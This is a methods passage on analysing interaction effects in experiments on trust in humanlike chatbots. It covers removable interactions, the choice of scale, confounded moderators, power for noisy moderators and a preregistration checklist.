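Researchers can measure trust only indirectly, through numbers that people choose on a scale. A drop from 75 to 65 may not reflect the same change in trust as a drop from 60 to 50. In *On interpretation of interactions* (1978), Loftus argued that results such as the probability of remembering a word are interesting only as signs of something underlying, such as memory strength. Whether there is an interaction can depend on how the measured result relates to the underlying quantity.

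An interaction can disappear when scores are converted to the underlying trust they measure, even if their order stays the same. In the invented result in which an error's effect weakens, the plain chatbot's score fell from 70 to 50 and Emma's from 75 to 65, an interaction of 10 points. Suppose the scores 50, 65, 70 and 75 correspond to underlying trust of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The plain chatbot then falls from 2 to 0 and Emma from 3 to 1. Both lose 2 units, so there is no interaction in underlying trust.

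No such rescaling can remove the interaction in the first invented table, where the plain chatbot fell from 70 to 50 and Emma from 80 to 40. On any scale that keeps the scores in order, Emma's score starts above the plain chatbot's and ends below it, so it must fall further. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) calls an interaction "removable" if a change of scale can eliminate it. Interactions whose lines cross on a graph are not removable.

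The averages in Sun and Wang's experiment also cross, since agreeing raised authenticity for the neutral agent and lowered it for the complimentary one. If those averages are accurate, the choice of scale can't explain the interaction. But neither simple effect was clearly different from zero, so the true averages may not cross. Agreement might, for example, make the neutral agent seem more authentic and have no effect on the complimentary one.

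Yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a passenger follows the chatbot's advice, have the same problem. Rohrer and Arslan illustrate it with simulated data on 10,000 employees, some of whom took part in a mentoring program. Mentoring reduced the share who quit from 46.0% to 32.1% among people working on site, and from 4.5% to 1.1% among those working remotely. The reduction was larger on site in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but larger for remote workers in relative terms (76% against 30%). A standard logistic regression, which uses a third scale, also shows a larger effect for remote workers.

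The best scale depends on the decision. A company that wants to keep as many employees as possible during the study should use percentage points. A railway that wants fewer passengers to board the wrong train should count the passengers who do, even if another scale would be better for testing a theory of trust.

The ends of a rating scale can also create false interactions, and may have done so with ELIZA's low trust ratings. Rohrer and Arslan recommend models that account for these limits, or that treat ratings as ordered categories instead of evenly spaced numbers. Cheng and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they reran their analysis with ordered categories, which makes uneven spacing a less likely explanation for their results.

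Correlations can differ between two groups even when the effect is the same in both, so comparing them doesn't test for an interaction. Suppose an error lowers trust by 20 points with both chatbots, but trust scores have a standard deviation of 20 among the plain chatbot's users and 25 among Emma's. If half the answers are wrong, the correlation between errors and trust is −0.5 for the plain chatbot and −0.4 for Emma. The correlation is weaker for Emma because other things cause more of the variation in its users' trust.

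### Two claims about cause and effect

"Humanlikeness moderates the effect of errors" can mean that errors affect people who see the chatbot as humanlike differently from people who don't, or that making the chatbot more humanlike would change the effect of errors. VanderWeele (2009), in *On the distinction between interaction and effect modification*, defines effect modification as one intervention having different effects in different groups, and interaction in terms of the effects of two interventions, so either can exist without the other.

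To test whether errors affect the two groups differently, the railway has to assign errors at random and measure perceived humanlikeness beforehand, since an error can change the rating. Passengers could chat briefly with Emma, rate how humanlike it seems, and then ask a question that Emma answers correctly or incorrectly.

To find out whether a plainer Emma would lose less trust after an error, the railway has to randomly assign both the error and the design. Nobody can assign passengers' perceptions directly, so the experiment only tests whether the design changes the effect of an error on trust. To attribute the interaction to *perceived* humanlikeness, the railway also needs evidence that the design changed that perception and didn't change the effect of errors in some other way, such as by making replies longer.

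When researchers can't assign the moderator, they often try to support a causal claim by adjusting for other characteristics. To show how this can fail, Rohrer and Arslan simulated a stress-reduction program that helped women more than men. Women were also more neurotic, but neuroticism had no effect of its own. The interaction between the program and neuroticism was 0.38. Adjusting for gender reduced it only to 0.33, while also adding the interaction between the program and gender reduced it to −0.02.

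Even adjusting for such interactions works only for characteristics that the researchers have thought of and measured well.

Measured moderators also require larger samples, because ratings contain noise. If 30% of the variation in humanlikeness ratings is noise and the AI's errors are assigned at random, the study needs about 1/0.7, or 1.4, times as many people as it would with noise-free ratings. In a survey where the AI's attribute is also a rating, equally noisy and uncorrelated with the first, it needs about twice as many. *Model-implied simulation-based power estimation* (2024) warns that ordinary calculations overestimate power for this reason. A tutorial, *Power Analyses for Interaction Effects in Cross-Sectional Regressions*, offers software that accounts for noise and for correlations between the predictors.

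### A checklist for preregistration

Preregistration means publishing the plan of a study before collecting the data. For an experiment on humanlikeness as a moderator, the plan should state:

1. **The claim.** Does the study ask whether an effect differs between people, or whether changing the design would change the effect?
2. **The versions.** List the exact levels of the attribute and the humanlike features, and what must stay the same, such as accuracy and length. Use at least three levels of humanlikeness if the theory predicts a curve.
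3. **The main outcome.** Name one, with its scale, and explain why that scale suits the question.
4. **The expected pattern.** Write down the predicted average for every group, which shows whether the effect should weaken, disappear or reverse.
5. **The smallest interaction that matters.** Give it in points, and call it I. A balanced 2 × 2 study needs about (11.2σ/I)² people for 80% power, or roughly 1,400 for an interaction of 0.3 standard deviations.
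6. **The regression.** Include the coding, the covariates and, for a measured moderator, the interactions between the attribute and the characteristics that might explain the result.
7. **The timing of measurements.** Measure moderators before the attribute can affect them. Say when the manipulation checks take place and what will happen if they fail.
8. **Exclusions.** Avoid rules that depend on how people responded to their version of the chatbot.
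9. **The number of tests.** Count every interaction that the study will test and name the correction.
10. **The meaning of a null result.** Set the margin for an equivalence test, and check that the sample is large enough to pass it if there is no interaction.
11. **The report.** Promise to publish the average, standard deviation and size of every group, and the interaction with its interval, whether or not it is significant.
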